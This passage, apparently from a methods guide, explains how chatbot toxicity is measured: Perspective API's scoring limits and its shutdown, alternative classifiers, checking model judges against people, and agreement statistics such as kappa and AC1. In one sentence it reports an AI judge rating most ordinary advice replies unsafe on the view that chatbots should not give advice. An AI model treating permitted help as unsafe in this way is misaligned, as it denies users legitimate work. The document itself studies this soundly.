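Software that uses Perspective API sends it a piece of text and gets back a score for each attribute requested. The example comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* receives a toxicity score of 0.9. Hartmann and colleagues note that the system does not use the surrounding conversation and, according to research they cite, scores only the first 501 characters. That is enough for most forum comments, but it is less than 100 words. A chatbot's reply can easily be longer, and an insult after the first 501 characters would not affect the score.

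A score of 0.7 looks like the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, and Perspective's documentation describes scores this way. According to documentation notes reposted by the software project ModsysML, three to ten crowd workers judged each comment in the training data, and a comment that six out of ten called toxic was labeled 0.6. According to another passage, quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would find it toxic.

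The model predicts the label for a text that nobody has rated, so a middling score can have two causes. People may be divided about the text, or the model's prediction may be uncertain even though people would all agree. "Some people have no business raising children" could score 0.5 for either reason. A tester who wants to find replies that divide people therefore can't rely only on scores near 0.5.

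High scores also mean less in ordinary text than they seem to. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half of the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 on such data really does mean a 70% chance of toxicity, which is odds of seven to three. If only one chatbot reply in ten is toxic, there are nine harmless replies for every toxic one. The odds then fall to seven to 27, and the chance that a reply with a score of 0.7 is toxic is about 21%. (This assumes that the toxic and harmless replies otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's data.)

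Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a gap of about this size in practice. They took 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK general election, spread evenly over Perspective's scale, and had five trained raters judge each one. At a score of about 0.7, the chance that a majority called the tweet toxic was only about 0.2. The strictest rater called 103 tweets toxic and the most lenient called 12, but the score overstated the chance of toxicity for every rater.

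Gehman and colleagues had argued that they could treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it to match observed frequencies. The results on the tweets suggest that this calibration does not hold for data with a different mixture. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, giving the toxic tweet the higher score in about 90% of random pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic tweet.

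The score reflects the model's certainty that a reply is toxic, not the severity of the toxicity, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Scores also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that a moderator relying on Perspective would act against four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. A bilingual chatbot could therefore appear much more toxic in German without behaving any differently.

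Testers must choose a threshold to turn scores into a toxicity rate, and that choice can affect the rate more than the differences between chatbots do. In the invented test above, the rate is 33% at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.7 and 8% at 0.8. Vidgen and colleagues found that one candidate had received two tweets scoring above 0.8 and ten scoring above 0.7. Researchers who test chatbots often use 0.5, although the documentation on ModsysML suggests trying 0.7 or 0.9 in studies of harassment.

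Vidgen and colleagues propose a remedy that also works for chatbot replies. Testers have people label a sample of their own data, with texts from every part of the scale, and use the labels to work out how likely a text with a given score is to be toxic. They can then estimate the number of toxic replies by adding up these probabilities instead of applying a threshold. If 50 replies each have a 0.2 chance of being toxic, about ten should be. On tweets that Vidgen and colleagues had held back, the correction reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.25 to 0.06. The correction still relies on the judgement of whoever labels the sample, and Vidgen and colleagues used the majority vote of five people.

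### Changing scores and the end of the service

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by running the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts through the API again in February 2023. They report that 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic than in 2020, though the counts in their table fall from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

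HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, added models over several months and kept the scores from when each one joined. If all the models had been scored on the same day, a more lenient Perspective might have lowered every rate without changing the order much. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models, the toxicity rate changed for 13 of them and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. One of Microsoft's models dropped two places even though its rate stayed at 9.6%.

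The least toxic models hardly moved, so a customer choosing from the top of the list would have been fairly safe. In the middle, the models' scores were so close that a difference of 1.7 percentage points corresponded to 12 places. Readers should probably not have relied on those middle ranks even before the software changed.

Old scores for the prompts cause another problem. Many tests use the 2020 scores to divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic, then report results separately for each group. When Pozzobon and colleagues divided the prompts using new scores, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. A likely reason is that only the harsher prompts still counted as toxic.

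After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, developers will not be able to fix these problems by rescoring old outputs. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help switching to another tool, and gives falling demand for a separate toxicity tool as one reason for the closure. Developers had relied on Perspective for years. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective used for scoring.

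Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that many researchers drew conclusions the tool could not support, for example by using a toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility.

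They also describe a circular process in which a developer uses Perspective to remove high-scoring text from a model's training data, and later to measure how toxic the model is. If the filter misses veiled insults and removes harmless text in African-American English, the model can learn the insults and not the dialect. Perspective will then give the model a good score, because it makes the same errors on the model's replies as it made on the training data. This is a good reason to test a model with a different instrument from the one used to filter its training data, though the argument doesn't establish how large the effect is.

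To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on those texts and see where its results differ from Perspective's, but they will not be able to get Perspective scores for chatbot replies written in 2027.

### Classifiers that could replace Perspective

Researchers can avoid silent changes by downloading a classifier and all using the same copy. Detoxify, one such classifier, uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the tone, so "Oh shit, I'm so sorry" is likely to get a high toxicity score. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but the model behind its main name can change, as Perspective did.

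Other downloadable classifiers, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy as input along with the text. This lets testers supply their own definition of toxicity, including a rule that agreeing with abuse counts as toxic. But two teams can use the same classifier to measure different things, and readers can't tell unless the teams publish their policies. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier combines a clearly stated concept with a version that researchers can specify exactly.

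Classifiers can disagree enough that the choice of classifier matters. Gugg and colleagues ran every reply in their study through all four of their classifiers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which resembles Fleiss' kappa but compares two raters. Most pairs scored below 0.20, close to chance. On replies to RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective scored 0.33 with a classifier trained to recognise hateful sentences, but only 0.02 with one that detects compliance with harmful requests. Even good classifiers would produce some of these low scores, because a tool for detecting insults should often disagree with one for detecting dangerous help, and kappa tends to be low when very few replies are toxic.

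### Checking a model judge against people

Many testers now use a model judge instead. A judge can read the whole conversation and follow a detailed rule, so in principle it can handle cases that Perspective gets wrong. Testers have to check whether a particular judge does so. They usually have people label a sample of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, then measure how often the people and the judge agree.

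The sample should consist of chatbot replies, because a scoring tool can do worse on them than on human writing. Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgements with Perspective's scores on 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. The two matched on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 outputs.

| Study | What the judge rated | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether replies broke a stated rule | 86.7% | 0.71 |
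| *IndicSafe* | Hate and offensive speech in South Asian contexts | not given | 0.66 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Harm in mental health counselling | 77.9% to 86.8% | 0.33 to 0.39 |

The first of these, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), has the most informative design, because two people labelled each of its 90 replies, and their agreement gives a baseline for the judge's score of 0.71. The raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, so the judge agreed with a person nearly as well as another person did. However, the raters were applying a stated rule, and the judge might do worse at predicting people's own views.

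*IndicSafe* (2026) compares GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on a 5% sample. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts, so a single average would have hidden where GPT-4o agreed least with the human labels.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) describes its judge as well aligned with two experts, citing agreement of up to 86.8%, but the kappa values are low. Both sets of figures can be true only if one label was so common that chance alone would have produced agreement on at least 64% of the replies. The judge caught more than 91% of the replies that the experts called harmful, but that figure leaves out harmless replies that it wrongly flagged, and those errors would raise a chatbot's toxicity rate.

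The human labels can be flawed too. Comparing a judge only with the majority label hides the replies that divided raters, which can make the judge look more accurate than it is. Kou and colleagues describe a different problem with tests that give each text only one category. If a text is both a threat and hate speech but the test lists only the threat, a detector that finds both loses points for reporting hate speech. They had ten experts mark every category that applied to each of 15,063 texts, and one detector that had done well with single labels did worse against the fuller ones.

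Model judges also disagree with each other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on replies about violence and crime, and on replies that offered advice in fields such as finance. The judges were more consistent on violence and crime. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice replies unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. This disagreement is about the definition of "unsafe", and a clearer instruction might settle it. GPT-4o mini gave every advice reply the same safety verdict, even in translation, but it had also written the replies.

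*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that look things up in documents, found that the safety ratings from two classifiers, Llama Guard and WildGuard, agreed with a kappa of 0.66. WildGuard's ratings agreed about as well, at 0.67, with a measure of whether the answers were accurate. This is odd for a safety rating and suggests that the instruments were partly responding to something other than harm. Overall trends were similar whichever instrument the researchers used, which is somewhat reassuring for people who only want to compare averages. But an instrument that misses veiled insults will still score a chatbot too favourably if most of its insults are veiled.

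### Why nine judges can be worth two

One way to handle unreliable judges is to use several and take a majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, because the others will usually outvote the one that is wrong. If they all make the same mistakes, adding judges barely improves the result.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine models from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

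effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of r = 0.391, the formula gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges soon helps very little, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At this correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On a second set of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

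Kohli did not test toxicity, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to it. Some correlation still seems likely, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. Also, when people split 55 to 45 on an item, a judge that gives the minority's answer is counted as wrong, even though nearly half of people agree with it. Toxicity has many such items. Nine judges that always gave the majority's answer would be unanimous on all of them, so a unanimous panel of models is poor evidence that people would agree.

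### Automated scores in laboratory reports

Leading laboratories' 2026 safety reports also rely on automated scoring. In its report on Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind attributed a small drop in text safety mostly to false alarms, after staff had read the replies that the software flagged. This check is sensible, but it can only make a chatbot look better, because reading the flagged replies doesn't reveal toxic ones that the software missed.

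Suppose that software flags 20 of 1,000 replies and staff decide that 15 are false alarms. The toxicity rate appears to fall from 2% to 0.5%. But if 2% of the other 980 replies are also toxic, the software has missed about 20, and the true rate is 2.5%. To estimate how many it missed, staff would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged replies. The sample would have to be fairly large, because at that rate 100 replies would contain only about two toxic ones, and staff might disagree about which replies are toxic.

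## Measuring how far human raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when the raters are guessing. If two people each call a random 5% of replies toxic without reading them, they will agree 90.5% of the time, because nearly all of their answers are "not toxic". Researchers therefore usually report a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

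### Fleiss' kappa, step by step

Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters. Every item needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different items, which suits projects that use crowd workers.

Suppose that five raters each judge ten replies. The calculation starts with pairs of raters. Five raters make ten pairs. If four of them call a reply toxic, those four make six pairs that agree, and the fifth rater disagrees with each of the other four. Agreement on that reply is therefore 0.6. For K raters, of whom t call the reply toxic, the formula is:

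agreement on an item = (t × (t − 1) + (K − t) × (K − t − 1)) ÷ (K × (K − 1))

| Toxic votes | Number of replies | Pairs that agree, out of ten | Agreement on each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |

The ten values add up to 8.2, so the mean agreement is 0.82.

The next step is to work out how much agreement chance would produce. The raters cast 14 toxic votes out of 50, or 28%. If toxic votes fell on replies at random, two votes on the same reply would both be "toxic" with a probability of 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.078. They would both be "not toxic" with a probability of 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.518. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, about 0.597. Kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

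kappa = (mean agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.597) ÷ (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.55

Kappa can also fall below 0, if the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

A kappa from ten replies is very imprecise. Without the one reply that all five raters called toxic, kappa falls from 0.55 to 0.375. Studies should therefore give a margin of error, but many calculate it wrongly. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet shows that the usual formula, built into popular statistics software, is not valid for confidence intervals. One alternative is to repeatedly resample the rated replies and measure how much kappa varies.

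### When toxic replies are rare

Kappa behaves most strangely when toxic replies are rare, as they are when most chatbots answer ordinary prompts. Suppose five raters judge 100 replies. All five call 94 of them harmless, and each of the other six gets one toxic vote. Mean agreement is 97.6%. But only 1.2% of the votes are "toxic", so chance agreement is 97.63%, and kappa is about −0.01.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, since raters who almost always agree get a score no better than chance would produce. The low score makes some sense here because no reply got a second toxic vote, so there is no sign that any two raters recognised the same reply as toxic. If five of the six toxic votes had gone to one reply and the sixth to another, agreement would have been only two percentage points higher, at 99.6%, but kappa would have been an excellent 0.83.

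The raters may still be good at the job. Perhaps the chatbot wrote nothing toxic and the six votes were slips. If so, the raters never saw a real insult, and they might have agreed perfectly about one.

The effect also appears in real data. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) built the ToxiChat dataset from 2,000 Reddit threads and added replies from two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3. Five crowd workers judged whether each comment was offensive, and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the earlier comments. Pairs of workers matched more often on the second task (85.1% against 82.8%), but its chance-corrected score was lower (0.22 against 0.42). The great majority of comments were neutral, so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement.

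A chance-corrected agreement score is undefined when both raters put every reply in the same category. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) checked a chatbot's replies in five interviews for impoliteness, and both human raters found none. Their actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance were both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

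Testers can avoid this problem by giving raters extra replies that are probably toxic. Kappa then measures agreement on the expanded set, and testers have to leave out the extra replies when they calculate the chatbot's toxicity rate.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different remedy, a statistic called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, and with p as the share of votes that are "toxic", the estimate is:

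chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess at random on the rest. He infers more guessing when votes split more evenly, so his correction for chance almost disappears when toxic votes are rare. For the 100 replies, the correction is only 0.024 and his coefficient, AC1, is 0.975. For the ten replies, AC1 is 0.70, compared with a kappa of 0.55.

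Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend always using AC1. In their study, three evaluators classified 57 medical trials, including by whether each trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. On that question, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. Zec and colleagues consider the AC1 figure plausible because it is in line with the observed agreement, which they give as 0.842. But AC1 can't be higher than the observed agreement used to calculate it. The 0.842 seems to be the share of trials on which all three raters agreed, and the agreement between pairs of raters works out at about 0.895.

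Their counts also make the low kappa look reasonable. The three raters put four, zero and six trials in the "community" category. Those ten votes were spread over nine trials, so only one trial got two of them. The raters agreed that most trials were of the ordinary kind and hardly agreed at all about which ones were not. (The confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, so the figure says little either way.)

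Better evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answers. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. They resampled the judgements into 384 rating sessions that differed in difficulty, number of possible answers and how lopsided the right answers were. Because they knew which agreements were wrong, they could estimate how many were lucky guesses and subtract them. When 99% of the right answers were the same, true reliability averaged 0.56, while AC1 averaged 0.62 and kappa 0.04. Plain percentage agreement, which experts generally regard as the worst measure, best predicted which sessions were more reliable, although it overestimated reliability by 13 percentage points on average.

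The main objection to AC1 is that raters can score high without recognising the same things. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that Gwet's estimate of chance agreement equals the probability that two unrelated raters would disagree. In their example, two raters each choose the common label for 90% of items and never choose the rare label for the same item. The raters agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

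The same weakness appears with the 100 replies. If five people each flagged a random 1.2% of the replies without reading any, they would get an AC1 of about 0.976 on average, almost the same as the 0.975 that the raters in the example got.

The disagreement is partly about how much credit each kind of agreement deserves. Zhao and colleagues subtract lucky guesses, then give agreement on the common answer as much credit as agreement on the rare one. That makes sense for bars, and for a company that only wants to know how often a second rater would overturn a verdict. But a toxicity test is meant to find toxic replies, and raters can score well on AC1 without being able to find them. Kappa is the safer statistic for this purpose, as long as the raters saw enough toxic replies for it to be informative.

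### Agreement on toxic replies alone

Another remedy is to ignore agreement about harmless replies. Testers take each toxic vote and calculate how often another rater of the same reply also voted "toxic":

agreement on toxic replies = sum of t × (t − 1) over all replies ÷ sum of t × (K − 1) over all replies

For the ten replies, this is 38 ÷ 56, or 68%. For the 100 replies, it is zero, which is a clearer description of the situation than −0.01 or 0.975.

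The choice of agreement measure can change which rater looks better. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* compared two raters with a senior rater. Each of the two made 1,170 decisions about whether a listed reason for using a catheter applied to a patient. The second rater agreed with the senior rater more often overall, at 94.0% against 91.2%. But when the senior rater said yes, the first rater also said yes 82% of the time and the second only 75%.

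The measure does not correct for chance, so raters who tossed a coin for every reply would get about 50%. The version in the catheter study compares people with one senior rater in one direction only, so someone who said yes to everything would get 100%. When toxic votes are rare, the result depends on very few of them.

No single statistic measures agreement well when toxicity is rare. The simplest solution is to publish the vote counts. "94 replies with no toxic votes and six with one" is shorter than an explanation of AC1, and a reader can calculate any of these statistics from it.

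### Ordered scales and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa treats labels as unordered. On a five-point scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic", it counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. It also can't handle items with different numbers of ratings, which are common when crowd workers drop out.

Krippendorff's alpha solves both problems. It uses disagreement instead of agreement:

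alpha = 1 − (average distance between two ratings of the same item ÷ average distance between any two ratings in the data)

Testers choose how to measure the distance between two ratings. With yes-or-no ratings, the distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Alpha is then almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For the ten replies, alpha is 0.56 and kappa is 0.55. With an ordered scale, larger gaps between ratings can count for more. The calculation uses whatever pairs of ratings exist, so it still works when some ratings are missing.

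The choice of distance can matter a great deal. Suppose two raters score four replies from 1 to 5, and their pairs of scores are 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 4 and 5, and 5 and 4. They never give the same score, but they clearly agree about which replies are worse.

| Distance between two scores | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 0 if equal, 1 if different | −0.17 |
| Based on rank order | 0.65 |
| Squared difference | 0.825 |

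A report that gives only "Krippendorff's alpha" therefore leaves out something important. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, reports both alpha and Fleiss' kappa for ratings from 0 to 2. Three raters judged two qualities, and kappa was lower than alpha on both because it gave no credit when raters chose neighbouring scores.

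If the ratings are numbers, such as a score from 0 to 100, testers can use an intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between ratings of the same item)

The intraclass correlation is high when replies differ a lot from one another and raters differ little about each reply. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that kappa with squared distances estimates the same quantity.

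Versions of the intraclass correlation differ in how they treat strict raters. Suppose one rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a stricter rater scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. A version that measures consistency gives a perfect 1, because the second rater's scores are always one point higher. A version that measures absolute agreement gives 0.77. Consistency is enough for ranking chatbots if the same people rate all of them. Testers who count replies scoring at least 4 as toxic need absolute agreement, because the first rater would find one toxic reply and the second would find two.

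Some versions of a reliability coefficient describe a single rater, and others describe the average of several raters, which is always more reliable if the raters agree at all. A published value can therefore look impressive simply because it describes an average.

| Ratings | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Unordered labels from two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| Unordered labels, same number of ratings for every item | Fleiss' kappa |
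| An ordered scale, or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha, with the distance stated |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation, with the version stated |

### "Slight", "fair" and "moderate"

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
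| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their ranges were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, and did not base them on evidence about how much agreement a study needs. Other authorities recommend minimum values of 0.67 or 0.80. The kappa of 0.55 for the ten replies is "moderate" by Landis and Koch's ranges but below both of these minimums.

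The labels also give researchers a reason to choose a flattering statistic. In the catheter study, Fleiss' kappa for all three raters was 0.611, which is "substantial", while AC1 for the same decisions was 0.886, which would be "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the labels for AC1, because AC1 tends to be higher than kappa, often much higher. They trace this use of the labels back at least to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

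How much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for. Ratings with a kappa of 0.5 may be fine for comparing two chatbots on thousands of replies, since many individual errors will cancel out, but they would be a poor basis for punishing a user over a single message.

### Published values

Few studies report how far raters agree on the toxicity of chatbot replies. ToxiChat is one of the most useful because the same workers judged human and chatbot comments. They judged whether each comment was toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, intentionally or not. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 overall, 0.45 for human replies and 0.32 for chatbot replies.

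Baheti and colleagues think that agreement was lower on chatbot replies because more of them were incoherent. The workers found about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's implausible in context, and it is hard to judge whether nonsense is offensive. Incoherence is probably part of the explanation, but the chatbots were also offensive less often than the humans, and alpha tends to fall when one label becomes rarer, even if the raters are just as good. The published figures are not enough to separate the two causes. Current chatbots rarely write nonsense, so incoherence should matter less today and the rarity of offensive replies should matter more.

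Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, collected ratings of replies from more recent models. Their software, EvoTox, rewrites a prompt again and again to draw more toxic replies from a model. To check the results, they ran two surveys, each with 15 psychologists and psychotherapists who rated 30 replies on a five-point scale. Half of the replies answered the original prompts and half answered the rewritten ones. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 in one survey and 0.43 in the other. (The paper also mentions a range of 0.41 to 0.60, but that is only the "moderate" band from Landis and Koch.)

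One feature of this design raised kappa and another lowered it. Replies to the original prompts had an average rating of 1.6 and replies to the rewritten ones 4.5, so the raters faced few borderline cases. But Fleiss' kappa ignored the order of the scale, so two therapists who gave the same toxic reply a 4 and a 5 counted as disagreeing completely. If Corbo and colleagues had asked only whether each reply was toxic, kappa would probably have been much higher.

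They did merge categories in another part of the study, where people compared how natural pairs of prompts sounded. Reducing five options to three raised kappa from 0.37 to 0.69 for one pair of methods and lowered it slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13, for another. The number of options can therefore change kappa a great deal, even with the same raters and answers.

Other recent values come from text that people wrote. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three game researchers judged 100 messages from viewers of video game streams, half of which a language model had labelled toxic. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of researchers ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 and averaged 0.55. When they classified the type of toxicity in each toxic message, the average dropped to 0.32. The paper calls this "moderate", but it is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports an alpha of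 0.81 for how respectful comments were, using a version of alpha that counts small disagreements less than large ones.

| Study | What people rated | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheti and colleagues | Reddit comments and chatbot replies | Offensive or not | Alpha 0.42 |
| Corbo and colleagues | Model replies, half from a search for toxic ones | Five levels of toxicity | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 and 0.43 |
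| *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* | Viewers' messages, half of them toxic | Toxic or not | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.55 |
| *Rating the Raters* | Comments | Ordered levels of respect | Ordinal alpha 0.81 |

### Why the values cannot be ranked

The value in the last column is highest for the raters of respect and lowest for the ToxiChat workers, but the column is not a reliable ranking of the raters. The studies used different statistics, scales and mixtures of text, and any of these can change the value even if the raters stay the same.

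The mix of toxic and harmless replies can by itself change kappa a great deal. Suppose raters each recognise 80% of toxic replies and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa will be about 0.58 if half of the replies are toxic, but about 0.18 if 2% are. The game researchers judged a sample that was half toxic by design. In ToxiChat, the published agreement figures imply that only about 18% of the ratings were "offensive", even though Baheti and colleagues had deliberately included many threads that a classifier considered offensive. This difference in the mix could account for the entire gap between 0.55 and 0.42.

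Agreement also depends on how difficult the items are. Raters will agree more on a set of slurs and weather reports than on a set of sarcastic remarks. Stricter instructions also raise agreement. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, they raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 on the same tweets. A low kappa by itself, such as the 0.1 in the chatbot competition DSTC10, could mean that the raters were careless, the definition was vague, people sincerely disagreed or almost nothing was toxic.

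Comparing agreement scores is reasonable when the items, the scale and the statistic stay the same, as they did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Otherwise, a higher kappa is not evidence of better raters or a better definition.

### Agreement within a team and between teams

Even in a well-designed study, a high kappa describes agreement only among people who worked under the same rules. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested what happens when separate teams each try to reach high agreement on the same task. Six pairs of researchers rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on how appropriate, informative and humanlike they were. Each pair started with the same one-sentence definitions and wrote its own guidelines.

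In two of the pairs, the partners rated 50 replies separately and calculated a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. If the average over the three qualities was below 0.7, they discussed their differences for up to 30 minutes and rated the same 50 replies again in a new order. Once they reached 0.7, they moved on to 50 new replies. Both pairs reached 0.7, and they needed fewer attempts with the second set. The other four pairs moved to new replies after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7. Part of the first two pairs' success may therefore have come from remembering what they had agreed about particular replies.

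The partners agreed with each other more than with members of the other pair because the two pairs had different guidelines. One pair judged how informative a reply was by how specific it was. The other considered its length and whether it was factually correct. A long, accurate but vague reply would do well under the second set of rules and badly under the first. Each pair could apply its rules consistently, but the two pairs were measuring different things under the same name. High agreement within each pair could not show which of them, if either, was measuring how informative a reply was.

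Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowd workers, keeping only those who had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers in a trial. The table shows agreement between workers who used the same guidelines and between workers who used different ones.

| Guidelines | Appropriate | Informative | Humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Second pair's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
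| One worker with each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The researchers' agreement did not carry over to the workers, even though all the workers had passed the trial. Some of the rules that made the researchers agree may have come up only in conversation and never been written down, so another laboratory that follows the published guidelines may not reproduce the ratings.

Agreement between teams held up fairly well on appropriateness, better than on some other qualities. Workers who used guidelines from two of the other pairs agreed more across the two sets (0.57) than within either one (0.38 and 0.47). Separate guidelines do less harm when people already share an idea of what a word means, and all the pairs had understood "appropriate" to mean roughly that a reply made sense in context.

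Toxicity probably falls somewhere in between. Most teams would treat a racist insult the same way regardless of their guidelines, but they could easily write opposite rules about quoted slurs or cold refusals. One team could count every slur as toxic, another could exempt quotations, and both could report a kappa of 0.8. The first team would then report a high toxicity rate for a chatbot that teaches history, and the second would report a low one.

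Lee and colleagues recommend that teams record the discussions in which they settle difficult cases and publish detailed notes or transcripts along with the guidelines. Other people could then see the rules and object to them, though publishing would not make the rules right. A more direct test is to give the same replies and guidelines to a second group of raters who have never spoken to the first, and measure agreement between the two groups.

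## Finding out why raters disagree

A low kappa shows that raters disagree, but testers need to know why, because each cause calls for a different remedy. Suppose again that two of the five raters see nothing toxic in "Some people have no business raising children." They may have clicked without reading. They may have taken the remark to be about negligent parents in general, or thought that only slurs count as toxic. Or they may have read it carefully, understood the question and not found the remark toxic.

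| Cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless ratings | Have raters judge some replies twice, and record how long they take | Remove careless raters and collect new ratings |
| Ambiguous text or missing context | Show the context to a random half of the raters | Show it to everyone, and note which replies still have several readings |
| Unclear instructions | Give the old guidelines to one random half and revised ones to the other | Use the clearer guidelines and rate again |
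| Real differences in judgement | Compare agreement within groups of raters and between them | Keep the individual ratings, and recruit the people whose judgement matters |

Testers should look for real differences last, because careless clicking and vague questions can easily pass for differences of opinion.

### Careless ratings

Careful raters should usually give a reply the same rating twice. Testers can check this by mixing earlier replies, for example 40 of them, into a later session in a new order. If a rater who calls 30% of replies toxic repeats 37 of the 40 ratings, the rater is probably applying a stable standard. A rater who labeled 30% of replies toxic at random would repeat only about 23. When two raters each repeat their own ratings but disagree with each other, carelessness is probably not the reason.

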